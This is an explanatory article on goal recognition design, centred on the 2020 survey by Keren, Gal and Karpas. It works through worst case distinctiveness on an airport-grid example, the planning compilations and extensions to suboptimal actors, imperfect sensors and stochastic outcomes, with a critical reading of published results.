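# The 2020 survey of goal recognition design by Keren, Gal and Karpas

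## What the survey covers and how it divides the problem

Goal recognition is the task of inferring from an agent's observed behaviour which of several possible goals it is pursuing. For example, a security officer might watch a passenger cross an airport terminal and guess which gate she is heading for. Computer scientists have written programs for this task since at least the 1980s. Such a program typically takes a list of possible goals and a record of what the agent has done so far, and returns the goals that fit the record. Many recent programs use methods from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A program that can compute good routes to each gate can also check whether the passenger's path so far is a sensible start towards one of them.

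Goal recognition design (GRD) begins before the agent acts. The designer uses a model of the setting and a list of goals to work out how long an agent could act before an observer could be sure of its goal, and which changes to the setting would reveal the goal sooner. Because there is no observed behaviour to work from, the analysis has to cover every sequence of observations that could occur. In their conference tutorial *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren and Yeoh (2019) describe goal recognition as an online task and GRD as offline work that makes the online task easier.

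*Goal Recognition Design*, a seven-page paper by Keren, Gal and Karpas in the survey track of the 2020 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), reviews the research up to that year. Sarah Keren was then at Harvard University, and Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas were at the Technion in Israel. The survey is partly a review of their own work, because Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), also titled *Goal Recognition Design*, posed the problem, named it and introduced its first measure. The survey aims to break a goal recognition design (GRD) problem into components and to place each later extension against them. It lists intrusion detection, computer games, human-robot collaboration and assisted living as potential applications. In a smart home, for instance, someone might rearrange the furniture so that a monitoring system can tell early that a resident is heading for a hot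 oven.

### A terminal with two gates

The survey's running example is an airport whose managers want to know early which gate each passenger is heading for. The passenger is the actor, the agent whose goal is in question, and whoever or whatever tracks her is the observer. Keren and Yeoh represent the room as a five-by-five grid with one entrance in the middle of the near wall and two gates in the far corners, domestic on the left and international on the right. Passengers move one square at a time, forwards, backwards or sideways, and each move costs 1.

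This example assumes that passengers take a shortest route, that they do not know or do not care that someone is watching, and that the observer sees every move. A shortest route to either gate takes six moves, four forwards and two sideways in any order, so each gate has fifteen shortest routes. A step to the left reveals that a passenger is going to the left-hand gate, because no shortest route to the right-hand gate includes one. Steps forwards from the entrance are consistent with both gates, so a passenger can walk four steps up the middle of the room to the far wall before she has to turn and reveal her gate. This maximum of four steps is the terminal's worst case distinctiveness (WCD).

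Now the managers put a fountain directly in front of the entrance, blocking only the step from the entrance to the square ahead. Every passenger has to start with a step to the left or right, which reveals her gate and reduces WCD from 4 to 0. Neither gate is further away than before, because five of the fifteen shortest routes to each gate begin with a sideways step and remain open. In the 2014 paper, Keren and colleagues also draw a layout with more barriers that reduces WCD to 0, but they prefer the single barrier because it changes the room less.

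### Worst case distinctiveness

The general definition needs a few terms. A plan is a sequence of actions that takes the actor from its starting state to a goal, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A legal plan is one that the actor might follow under the model's assumptions, which in the airport means any shortest route. A path is the beginning of a legal plan, and it may be as short as no action at all. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019), in *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments*, call a path non-distinctive when what the observer perceives of it could fit more than one goal. For a recognition model $R$, with $\Pi_{nd}(R)$ for the set of its non-distinctive paths and $C(\pi)$ for the cost of a path $\pi$, they define

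$$\mathrm{WCD}(R) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{nd}(R)} C(\pi).$$

WCD is the highest cost an actor can incur while its goal is still in doubt. When every action costs 1, WCD is a number of steps. The open terminal has five non-distinctive paths: standing at the entrance, and taking one, two, three or four steps forwards. The longest costs 4, so WCD is 4. With the fountain in place, only the empty path is non-distinctive, so WCD is 0. The empty path fits every goal in any setting, so WCD can never fall below zero. In a fully observed setting like this one, a WCD of zero means that the first action reveals the goal.

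Two facts from the 2014 paper make the WCD useful. First, if a path is non-distinctive, so is every shorter beginning of it, because a path that fits two goals after four steps must also have fitted both after three. Once an agent's goal has been recognised, it therefore stays recognised. Second, in a fully observed setting with unit costs, an observer who has seen more actions than the WCD has at most one goal left to consider.

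WCD is deliberately a worst-case measure. Even if ninety-nine passengers in a hundred turned at the first step, the open terminal would still have a WCD of 4, because someone might take the route up the middle. This suits a designer who needs a guarantee better than one who cares about the average passenger. Researchers on stochastic models later added a measure that weights the goals by their likelihood.

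### Environment, actor, observer and design

Because GRD has to account for every possible observation sequence, its model must specify where these sequences come from. In the survey, Keren and colleagues trace them to the three components of a recognition model. The environment determines what is possible, the actor determines what is plausible, and the observer determines what is visible. A separate design model, which has four elements, specifies all the changes the designer may make to the recognition model.

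| Part | What it specifies | In the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Possible goals, starting state, actions and their costs | Two gates, one entrance, one-square moves at cost 1 |
| Actor | The legal plans for each goal | The fifteen shortest routes to each gate |
| Observer | A sensor model: what the observer perceives when the actor acts | Every move, exactly as it happens |
| Modifications, $M$ | The single changes open to the designer | A barrier that blocks one move |
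| Transition function, $\delta$ | The recognition model that results from a modification | The same terminal without the blocked move |
| Constraints, $\varphi$ | Which sequences of modifications the designer may apply | Both shortest routes must stay at six moves |
| Score, $U$ | How good a recognition model is | WCD, where lower is better |

The environment is described separately from the actor. In the airport example, the environment allows plans in which a passenger circles the room twice before boarding, but the assumption about the actor excludes them. If that assumption is wrong, the WCD is wrong too, even though the airport's layout hasn't changed. Similarly, the observer's sensor model covers only what the observer perceives, while the actor's knowledge of its surroundings is part of the description of the actor.

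A GRD problem is then a pair, an initial recognition model and a design model, and a solution is a permitted sequence of modifications that leads to the best score. The 2014 version is a special case. Let $A_\neg$ be the set of actions that the designer removes, and let $C^*(g)$ be the cost of the cheapest plan to goal $g$. The problem is

$$\min_{A_\neg}\ \bigl(\mathrm{WCD}_{\text{after}},\ |A_\neg|\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^*_{\text{after}}(g) = C^*_{\text{before}}(g) \ \text{ for every goal } g.$$

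The designer first minimizes WCD, then looks for the smallest set of removals that achieves that minimum. The survey uses a looser constraint, which may be a budget for modifications or a limit on how much the cost of an optimal plan may increase. Keren and colleagues justified the original constraint on grounds of user comfort, though it protects only the length of the shortest route. The fountain eliminates ten of the fifteen shortest routes to each gate, and the model does not account for any crowding on the other five.

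### The assumptions of 2014 and their later relaxation

Keren and colleagues' first model explicitly assumed that actors behave optimally, that actions have certain outcomes, and that both the actor and the observer see everything. The survey's restatement adds a condition that was only implicit in the original, that actors are indifferent to being watched. This is called keyhole recognition, as distinct from adversarial recognition, where the actor tries to conceal its goal, and intended recognition, where the actor tries to help. The only modification the designer could make was to remove actions. Keren and colleagues presented the model as a first stage and left the harder cases to later work.

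The survey's summary table sorts the 2014 paper and the work that followed it by environment, actor type, sensor model, measure and kind of modification. Of its fourteen entries, eleven are offline, meaning the analysis is complete before the actor starts, and three are online, meaning an observer intervenes while the actor is under way.

Researchers most often dropped the assumption that the actor is optimal and indifferent. In six entries the actor may act suboptimally within a fixed limit, guard its privacy or hide its target. In a seventh, from 2020, Keren and other co-authors gave the actor only partial knowledge of its surroundings. Four entries have an observer with incomplete or noisy observations. Only two have actions with uncertain outcomes, and Christabel Wayllace is the first author of both. The environment column labels a paper by Masters and Sardina "continuous", which describes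 the space the actor moves through rather than the reliability of its actions. No entry combines uncertain outcomes with an actor that departs from optimal behaviour, although that combination would fairly describe most real passengers.

Three entries keep the original assumptions about actor, observer and outcomes but change something else. Son and colleagues solved the 2014 problem with a different kind of software. Mirsky and colleagues described behaviour with a plan library, a set of rules for building plans, and removed rules from it. In an earlier paper, Mirsky and colleagues let the observer ask the actor questions.

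The table also shows how widely the original tools are used. Nine of the fourteen entries use WCD, but none of the online entries do. Those use the probabilities of goals or facts that must hold on the way to a goal. Five entries rely on action removal alone. The entry by Masters and Sardina involves no modification, as Keren, Gal and Karpas acknowledge, so it is only loosely a design model.

Eight of the fourteen entries have none of the survey's three authors, so other groups had taken up the problem by 2020. (The K. Gal on both of Mirsky's papers is Kobi Gal, not Avigdor Gal. Kobi Gal presents the plan-library work in *Plan recognition design*, among the research projects on a Ben-Gurion University page.) The classification is still the founders' own, and it includes work that did not begin as GRD. In 2011, three years before the field had a name, Bisson and colleagues published their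 method for provoking an opponent into revealing its intentions.

### Changing the setting or changing the behaviour

An actor can make its goal easy or hard to recognize without a designer's help. In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning*, MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2018) study an actor that chooses its actions to inform an observer. In their example, a robot has to spell BASH with lettered blocks, and the observer thinks the word might be HABS. The efficient first move is to pick up the H, which fits both words. The robot instead picks up the S, because only an efficient plan for BASH would start that way. It may even delay reaching its goal if that informs the observer sooner. MacNally and colleagues took direct inspiration from the 2014 paper, which also observed that an optimal actor's goal can be hard to recognize. Instead of changing the setting, they let the actor deviate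 from optimal behavior.

An agent can also use the same freedom to hide its goal. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) describe a range of behaviours that reveal or hide goals. Legible or transparent action narrows down the goals an observer has to consider, obfuscation keeps several in play, and deception can make a decoy look likelier than the real goal. They trace one of two lines of research on hiding goals back to the 2014 paper.

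In the open terminal, a passenger who wants to make her gate clear can turn left at the entrance, and one who wants to hide it can walk up the middle. Both routes take six moves. The fountain removes that choice. This is why Keren, Gal and Karpas present GRD as a third approach beside explaining and obfuscating, and as a possible complement to them, because a low WCD leaves a cooperative actor with less to explain.

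GRD is more closely related to methods that alter an agent's circumstances. One of these is environment design, which Zhang, Chen and Parkes (2009) define in *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*. An interested party cannot redesign the agent, so it makes limited changes to the agent's surroundings. Their framework has a set of environment changes, an admissibility condition, a transition function and a goal function, which correspond almost one for one to the four elements of the survey's design model. Keren, Gal and Karpas therefore class GRD as a form of environment design. However, Zhang and colleagues mostly want to induce particular decisions, and much of their paper concerns an agent whose preferences the designer has to learn over repeated encounters. In GRD's airport example, the managers want to be able to tell which gate a passenger has chosen, but do not mind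 which one it is.

Keren, Gal and Karpas also compare action removal to a social law, a restriction that designers set in advance for a whole population of agents. The standard example comes from *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995). If every robot in a building keeps to the right of the path, none will meet head-on, and they need no central controller or negotiation at each encounter. Shoham and Tennenholtz also require that robots can still reach their destinations reasonably efficiently, since a ban on all movement would prevent collisions too. This requirement corresponds to the cost constraint in GRD. The two kinds of restriction serve very different purposes, though. A traffic law keeps many agents out of one another's way and works only if their programmers obey it, whereas a barrier such as a fountain helps an observer recognize one actor's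 goal at a time and needs no obedience. The comparison also applies only to action removal, because adding a camera doesn't restrict what agents can do.

Later work supports the view of GRD as one use of a more general tool. In *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign*, Pozanco, Pereira and Borrajo (2024) treat it as one of several objectives that a designer might pursue by removing actions, and call it "goal transparency". On the same grid as the airport, removing one move brings WCD to 0. Their "goal privacy" objective requires removing four moves, after which every optimal actor must make four moves before its goal can be recognised. Barriers across the last forward step in each of the four outer columns would achieve this, because the middle column would become the only shortest way to the far wall, while both gates would remain six moves away.

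## Measuring and reducing WCD when actions have certain outcomes

On a five-by-five grid, a person can find the WCD by looking at a drawing. Larger settings need an algorithm, because WCD depends on every legal plan to every goal, and there are usually far too many to list. Keren, Gal and Karpas developed such algorithms in several conference papers. In their 2019 journal article, Keren and colleagues combined this work for settings where each action has one certain outcome. The article also covers actors who take detours and observers who miss or confuse some actions.

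### Where the search can stop

Once the observer has recognised the goal, later actions cannot make it ambiguous again, and the algorithms rely on this. It also holds when the observer misses or confuses some actions, because an observer who has seen less of a path cannot rule out more goals. A search that builds paths one action at a time can therefore drop a path as soon as it fits only one goal. In the open terminal, such a search drops any path that steps sideways and extends only the path up the middle.

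This shortcut fails for some methods of goal recognition. Keren and colleagues give the example of a method that Ramirez and Geffner published in 2010. For each goal, it compares the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations with the lowest-cost plan that does not, and it selects the goal with the smallest difference in cost. If a passenger steps left at the entrance, the difference is 0 for the left-hand gate and 2 for the right-hand gate, so the method selects the left. If she then steps back, the difference is 2 for both gates, so the two gates tie. A search that dropped her path after the first step would miss this tie, so the algorithms below may give the wrong WCD for such a recogniser.

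### Two imagined actors and a small discount

Even with this shortcut, the search is slow, because it has to solve a planning problem for each remaining goal at every path it examines. In 2014, Keren and colleagues found a way to use an ordinary planner instead. Their latest-split compilation turns a question about two goals into a single planning problem with two imagined actors, who start together and have different goals. They can only move jointly until they split, and they move separately from then on. A joint move costs as much as two separate moves minus a small discount, $\varepsilon$. The planner minimizes the total cost of getting both actors to their goals, so it delays the split for as long as it can. The number of joint moves is the WCD for that pair of goals.

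In the airport, two actors who take shortest routes and share $k$ moves have a total cost of $12 - k\varepsilon$. They can share at most four moves, so with a discount of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the lowest total cost is 11.6. A fifth shared move would take one of them a step away from her gate and add two moves to her route, which would raise the total to 13.5.

The discount has to be too small to pay for a detour. Imagine a goal with two routes, one of ten steps that shares nothing with the route to another goal, and one of eleven steps that shares ten. With a discount above 0.1, the planner would choose the longer route and report ten shared steps, although no optimal actor would ever go that way. Keren and colleagues rule this out, for actions that cost 1, by requiring

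$$\varepsilon < \frac{1}{C^*(g_{n-1})},$$

where $g_{n-1}$ is the second most expensive goal to reach. No two optimal plans can share more steps than this goal costs, so the total discount stays below 1, the smallest possible detour. For the airport the limit is 1/6. That is cautious, since any discount below 2 would give the right answer on this grid, but a designer can calculate the limit without knowing the WCD.

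When there are more than two goals, the planner solves the problem for each pair, and the largest result is the WCD of the whole setting. This works because a path that fits three goals also fits any two of them. An airport with ten gates would need 45 such calculations. Putting ten actors into one planning problem would be much harder, because every action would need a separate version for each of the 1,023 groups of actors that might perform it.

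The 2014 paper compared latest-split with the step-by-step search on 710 problems. Latest-split cut the average time from 20.3 to 0.4 seconds in grid navigation and from 45.6 to 1.9 seconds in a word-building task with blocks. In a logistics domain it only cut the time by about half, from 59.6 to 27.5 seconds.

### Actors who can spare a few steps

Real passengers do not always take a shortest route. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2015), in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, extended the analysis to actors who behave suboptimally, either naively or on purpose. In the bounded version, a plan $\pi$ to goal $g$ is legal if

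$$C(\pi) \le C^*(g) + \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the extra cost that the actor can afford. The compilation gives each imagined actor a clock to enforce this limit.

A small budget of extra steps can raise WCD considerably. Suppose a passenger has taken $L$ steps and is now $d_1$ steps from one gate and $d_2$ from the other. Her gate is still in doubt if $L + d_1$ and $L + d_2$ are both at most $6 + \theta$. The gates are four steps apart, so $d_1 + d_2$ is at least 4, and adding the two conditions gives $L \le 4 + \theta$. With two extra steps ($\theta = 2$), she can walk up the middle, step aside and back on the way, and reach the far wall after six steps with both gates still two steps away. This raises WCD from 4 to 6. The result is calculated from the definition and agrees with the figure in the introduction to the 2019 article.

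Two later passages in that article require four extra steps for the same increase, and the 2020 survey also uses four in its illustration. In the illustration, a passenger follows a shortest route to the wrong gate and then crosses to her own. This takes four extra steps, but she would need fewer to stay unrecognised for six steps if she lingered in the middle. If every plan within the budget is legal, a budget of four extra steps raises WCD to 8.

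The fountain no longer helps against a passenger with two steps to spare, because she can go around it, return to the middle line and still reach the far wall after six steps. Keren and colleagues state that three barriers would reduce WCD to 0 in this case. However, a passenger who can retrace her steps can always take one step, return to the entrance and then reach either gate within the budget. So under the article's definition, ordinary barriers that preserve the shortest routes cannot reduce WCD below 2.

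### Missing, coarse and noisy sensors

Poor sensors can hide an actor's goal even when the actor's behaviour fits only that goal. In the model, each action produces either a signal that the observer receives or no signal. *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) dealt with missing sensors, where the observer sees some actions and misses others. Later work added coarse sensors, which give the same signal for several actions, and noisy sensors, which may give different signals for the same action. A path is non-distinctive if at least one sequence of signals it could produce also fits another goal.

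The survey returns to the terminal with the fountain, but now some squares have no sensor. If the square to the right of the entrance has none, the observer cannot distinguish a passenger who steps onto it from one who has not moved. WCD is therefore 1 even with the fountain, and adding one sensor on that square reduces it to 0.

When sensors are missing, how long an agent can go unrecognised can also depend on which goal it is pursuing. In another version of the terminal, without the fountain, an unmonitored square lies just to the right of the middle of the far wall. Passengers for the left-hand gate can go unrecognised for four steps, and those for the right-hand gate for five. The planner therefore has to consider each pair of goals in both orders.

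For these settings, Keren and colleagues use a more general compilation called common-declare. After every action, an imagined actor must declare the signal it produced before it can act again. The actor under analysis receives the discount while its signals match the other actor's or it produces no signal. Its first separate declaration exposes it and permanently ends the discount. An intermediate version, latest-expose, handles missing sensors more efficiently.

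Better sensors can never increase WCD, but sensors alone cannot reduce it below its value under full observation. In the open terminal, adding cameras cannot bring it below 4, because passengers for both gates can make the same first four moves.

### Four ways to change the setting

The 2019 article considers four kinds of modification. Two affect what the actor can do, and two affect what the observer can see.

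- Action removal bans an action altogether, as the fountain does.
- Action conditioning allows an action only when some extra condition holds, which can force the actor to do things in a certain order.
- Sensor placement makes a previously unseen action visible.
- Sensor refinement gives an action its own signal, so that the observer no longer confuses it with others.

Action conditioning can work where a ban would be too restrictive. In the airport, the managers could require passengers for the left-hand gate to collect a key from the near left corner. These passengers would have to start with a step to the left, which no optimal passenger for the other gate would take, so WCD would fall to 0. The shortest route to the left-hand gate would still take six steps, but only one of the fifteen six-step routes would remain.

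Keren and colleagues also describe a robot that rearranges blocks into one of two patterns. The observer can hear the gripper working but cannot tell what it is doing, and WCD is 3. A sensor on one block reduces it to 1. If the designer also restricts the gripper so that it can open wider but not close again, the robot has to lift the blocks in an order that reveals its goal, and WCD falls to 0. Banning the robot from moving any of the blocks would make one of the patterns impossible.

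### Searching through combinations of changes

To find the best redesign, a program can try every change on its own, then every pair, and so on. This guarantees the lowest WCD with the fewest changes, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. The pruned-reduce algorithm skips many of them. When the planner calculates WCD, it also returns two plans that share a longest non-distinctive path. A change that affects no action in either plan leaves that path in place, so it cannot reduce WCD. In the open terminal, the two plans contain eight different moves, so the program only needs to consider removing those eight of the 80 possible moves on the grid.

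In some settings, skipping changes in this way could discard the best solution. Keren and colleagues prove that it is safe under three conditions:

- Modifications are independent, so none has to come before another and their order makes no difference. If a sensor needed a new power outlet, for example, the algorithm might reject the outlet because it affects no action in the two plans.
- Breaking a constraint is permanent, so a forbidden set of changes cannot become acceptable when the designer adds more changes or reorders them.
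- No modification creates a new non-distinctive path.

All four kinds of modification meet these conditions if the designer limits the number of changes and does not let the maximum cost of a legal plan rise. Without the limit on cost, a ban that eliminates every shortest route could push actors onto longer routes that overlap more. The proof adapts strong stubborn sets, a technique that computer scientists first developed for checking programs automatically.

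### Results in eight domains

Keren and colleagues tested the methods on 3,732 problems from eight standard domains. Every action costs 1 in every domain except ISS-CAD (ISS), in which a robot must recognise which maintenance task an astronaut is carrying out. Each fully observed problem had two goals, and a program randomly generated versions with missing, coarse and noisy sensors. The planner had 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory per run.

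With optimal actors and full observation, latest-split averaged 0.3 to 4.2 seconds, depending on the domain. Common-declare took up to four times as long on the same problems. With noisy sensors, it averaged 160 seconds for block words and 109 for logistics, but less than 14 seconds in each of the other domains.

The table shows the average WCD in each domain. The first four columns of figures are for full observation, with an actor who may incur zero to three units of extra cost. The last three are for optimal actors and imperfect sensors.

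| Domain | +0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | Missing | Coarse | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 10.1 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 13.9 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| Grid with keys | 9.5 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Block words | 7.0 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 10.1 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 11.7 |
| Logistics | 0 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 11.7 | 13.4 |
| Intrusion detection | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
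| Depots | 1.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Campus | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| ISS | 42.0 | 43.0 | none solved | none solved | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.9 |

The grid navigation row matches the calculation for the airport. Every detour on a grid takes an even number of steps, so one extra step makes no difference and a second adds 2 to WCD. The other domains show that a setting that looks safe for optimal actors may not be safe for slightly careless ones. In the depots domain, one extra step raises the average WCD from 1.2 to 4.5.

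The figures for imperfect sensors are less reliable. With noisy sensors, the planner solved every grid navigation problem but only 10% of logistics problems and 11% of depots problems, and the unsolved ones may well have had a different average WCD. Some figures are also inconsistent. In intrusion detection, the average falls from 3.5 with missing sensors to 3.1 with coarse ones, although the planner solved all the problems in both groups and, by the article's own theorem, WCD cannot fall.

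Pruning helped most in the ISS domain. With full observation, pruned-reduce completed 120 problems, compared with 60 for the exhaustive search. On the problems that both completed, pruned-reduce examined an average of 7.9 sets of changes, while the exhaustive search examined 40. Keren and colleagues report that the two methods tied at 42 problems each for fully observed intrusion detection, and that the exhaustive search solved 25 problems and pruned-reduce 23 for depots with coarse sensors, although they also write that pruned-reduce solved more problems in every domain.

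The redesigns had modest effects. The program could make up to four changes and could not increase the optimal cost of any goal. With full observation and both kinds of action change available, it reduced WCD in 82% of grid navigation problems, by an average of 1.29. It reduced WCD in 61% of block words problems, by an average of 0.52, and in only 23% of depots problems. It did not reduce WCD in intrusion detection or ISS. The article reports an average reduction of 1.78 for logistics, which is hard to reconcile with the average WCD of 0 in the table above.

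When some actions were invisible, sensor placement reduced WCD in 71% of intrusion detection problems and 17% of ISS problems. Removing or conditioning actions still had no effect in either domain.

Pruned-reduce still has to calculate WCD for every set of changes it examines. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) identifies this as one of two main limitations of the field, because the calculations take too much computation when a setting has many possible layouts.

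### Other ways to solve the problem

In *Solving Goal Recognition Design using ASP*, Son, Sabuncu and colleagues (2016) replaced the planner with answer set programming (ASP), in which a programmer writes the rules a solution must satisfy and a general-purpose solver searches for one. Their fastest version first finds the actions that occur in optimal plans. It then searches for a set of actions to block that makes the longest path shared by any two goals as short as possible.

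They compared their programs with pruned-reduce on sixteen problems, blocking at most one or two actions. Their fastest version finished all sixteen within the five-hour limit, while pruned-reduce ran out of time on two problems when at most one action could be blocked and on three when at most two could. In the abstract, they claim a speed-up of up to three orders of magnitude over the state of the art, but on problems both methods finished, the largest gap in the results is about 80-fold, 33 seconds against 2,661.

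In 2019, Keren and colleagues reported a much smaller advantage for ASP, a time saving of up to 30%. However, they compared it with latest-split, which only calculates WCD, whereas Son and colleagues timed the whole search for a better design. ASP was faster in both comparisons, but it covered only optimal actors and full observation. The planning methods also handle detours and imperfect sensors.

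Mirsky, Kobi Gal and colleagues removed rules from plan libraries to make goals easier to recognise. They also defined plan recognition design, where the observer wants to know both the actor's goal and how the actor will reach it. Two passengers heading for the same gate by different routes would count as different cases. Gal and his co-authors introduced a new worst-case measure for this problem and reported reductions in three domains. According to the survey, their 2019 article used a variation of pruned-reduce.

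In *Solving Navigation-Based Goal Recognition Design Problems with Action Graphs*, Harman and Simoens avoid repeated planning. Their program works backwards from each goal to the start and builds a single graph of all the actions on shortest routes. Actions used to reach more than one goal form the non-distinctive paths. Starting with the longest of these paths, the program looks for an action it can remove because every goal reached through it has another route of the same length. If only some of the goals have an alternative, it blocks their routes just after the shared part, so that actors with those goals have to take the alternative.

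This method took 1.42 seconds on average, while pruned-reduce often exceeded a ten-minute limit. It is faster because it uses local rules instead of searching through combinations of changes. Harman and Simoens assume an optimal actor and do not consider sensor placement. They restricted this version to navigation because they could think of no other human environment where a designer could realistically prevent an action. They suggest that a designer could move objects in other environments. Their 2019 paper, which the survey includes, uses action graphs to choose which actions to remove or replace.

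## When actions have uncertain outcomes

In the terminal with the fountain, a passenger who steps right must be heading for the right-hand gate, because every step takes her where she means to go. Keren and colleagues then suppose that an actor reaches the intended square only 80% of the time and otherwise lands on a random neighbouring one. A step to the right might now be a failed attempt to go left, so it no longer proves which gate she wants.

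### Policies and expected cost

An actor whose actions can go wrong cannot rely on a fixed sequence of actions, because it may reach a state the sequence does not cover. It needs a policy, which gives an action for every state the actor might reach. Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP specifies the states, the actions, their costs $C(s,a,s')$ and the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.

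The same policy can cost more on one run than on another, so an optimal actor chooses the policy with the lowest expected cost, the average over many runs. If $V(s)$ is the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state $s$, then $V$ is 0 at the goal and elsewhere

$$V(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[C(s,a,s') + V(s')\bigr].$$

Suppose a step in the open terminal fails one time in ten and leaves the passenger where she was. She needs 1/0.9, or about 1.11, attempts per square on average, so walking four squares up the middle has an expected cost of 4.44.

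### Comparing goals in pairs

*Goal Recognition Design with Stochastic Agent Action Outcomes* (Wayllace, Hou and colleagues, 2016) uses MDPs to define stochastic GRD (S-GRD). The actor is optimal, and the observer sees both the action the actor chooses and the resulting state. This observer would not mistake a slip to the right for a decision to go right, so the survey's illustration better fits a later model in which the observer cannot see actions.

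The designer may block up to $k$ actions, as long as the lowest expected cost of reaching each goal stays the same. Wayllace and colleagues scored each design by expected cost, because the highest possible cost before recognition could be infinite. A robot with slipping wheels, for example, might slip any number of times. For each pair of goals, they followed actions that are optimal for both until the actor reached a state where its next action could reveal its goal. WCD was the highest expected cost of reaching such a state, over all pairs.

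They tested the method on 16 problems from four domains, in which each action failed 10% of the time. Blocking one action reduced WCD in five problems, and blocking up to two reduced it in eight. Allowing a third blocked action did not reduce WCD further in any problem where the computation finished within two days.

A year later, *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017) showed that this definition can give too low a value. Its example has three possible goals, $g_0$, $g_1$ and $g_2$, and every action costs 1. The actor has only one possible first action, which leads to state $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability.

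- From $s_1$, an actor that wants $g_0$ goes straight there, while one that wants $g_1$ or $g_2$ moves to $s_2$.
- From $s_2$, an actor that wants $g_1$ goes straight there, while one that wants $g_0$ or $g_2$ moves to $s_3$, which leads to both of those goals.

An actor that wants $g_2$ can always take two actions without revealing its goal. Its second action also fits $g_1$ if it lands in $s_1$, and $g_0$ if it lands in $s_2$. No single pair of goals covers both cases, as the table shows.

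| Goals compared | Hidden cost via $s_1$ | Hidden cost via $s_2$ | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_0$ and $g_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $g_0$ and $g_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| $g_1$ and $g_2$ | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| All three | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The 2016 definition therefore gives 1.5 instead of 2. Comparing goals in pairs is enough when each action has only one possible outcome, because WCD then depends on one longest path. Here chance decides which path the actor takes, and the actor's goal can be confused with a different goal on each path. Wayllace and colleagues had already suggested in 2016 that future work could use a definition over all goals.

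### Keeping track of all the goals

The corrected measure, all-goals WCD, depends on a record of which goals are still possible. The current state is not enough to determine this. An actor that reaches $s_3$ directly from $s_2$ might want $g_0$ or $g_2$, but one that came through $s_1$ must want $g_2$, because an actor that wanted $g_0$ would have gone straight there. Wayllace and colleagues therefore build an augmented MDP, in which each state carries a set $G'$ of goals that are still possible. If $G_a$ is the set of goals for which action $a$ is optimal in state $s$, then taking $a$ reduces the set to $G' \cap G_a$. The highest expected cost before recognition is

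$$V(s,G') = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[C(s,a,s') + V(s',\,G' \cap G_a)\bigr],$$

where an action that leaves fewer than two goals adds nothing. All-goals WCD is the value of $V$ at the start, when every goal is possible. This is almost the equation for an optimal policy, but with a maximum in place of the minimum, so standard MDP algorithms can solve it with little change. With only two goals, the old and new measures are the same.

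Keren and colleagues credit the extension to stochastic actions to the 2017 paper, but they use the 2016 definition of stochastic WCD, which the 2017 paper corrected. They describe stochastic WCD as the largest expected cost "over all non-distinctive policy prefixes".

The corrected method can overestimate WCD, as Wayllace points out in her doctoral dissertation, *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2021). Her example has four goals, and the first action again has two equally likely results. Actors heading for two of the goals can stay hidden longest after one result, and actors heading for the other two can stay hidden longest after the other. The augmented MDP combines the longer path after each result and returns 3, as if an actor could choose its goal after seeing the first action's result. An actor with a fixed goal can expect to stay hidden for at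 most 2.5 actions. The corrected method therefore gives an upper bound on WCD, which is sometimes exact, as in the three-goal example. Wayllace obtains the exact value by evaluating the policies separately, which can take much longer.

### Expected-case distinctiveness

Besides ignoring how likely the goals are, WCD cannot distinguish between two designs if the longest hidden path is the same in both, even if one of them exposes most actors much sooner. For these reasons Wayllace and colleagues also introduced expected-case distinctiveness (ECD). Each goal $g_i$ has a probability $w_i$, perhaps from a user's profile, and ECD is the value at the start of

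$$E(s,G') = \sum_a P(a) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[C(s,a,s') + E(s',\,G' \cap G_a)\bigr], \qquad P(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{g_i \in G_a} w_i.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of the actions add up to 1. In the three-goal example with equally likely goals, an actor stays hidden for 1.5 actions on average if it wants $g_0$ or $g_1$ and for 2 if it wants $g_2$, so ECD is 1.67.

The formula gives the same weight to every action that is optimal for a goal. In the open terminal, with reliable steps and equally likely gates, half the passengers therefore turn at the entrance, half of the rest turn after one step, and so on. ECD is then 0.94, although WCD is 4. If most real passengers prefer to walk straight ahead for as long as possible, the true average will be higher.

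### What blocking one or two actions achieved

In 2017, Wayllace and colleagues tested both measures on 22 problems from five domains, treating all goals as equally likely for ECD. Two domains were grids, two involved stacking blocks that could slip, and the fifth, Boxworld, had a delivery truck that went to the wrong city 20% of the time. The table gives four of the results.

| Problem | WCD at first | One block | Two blocks | ECD at first | One block | Two blocks |
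|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 grid, 3 goals | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 4×12 grid, 3 goals | 10 | 10 | 8.9 | 10 | 8.9 | 7.8 |
| Six coloured blocks, 3 goals | 14.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
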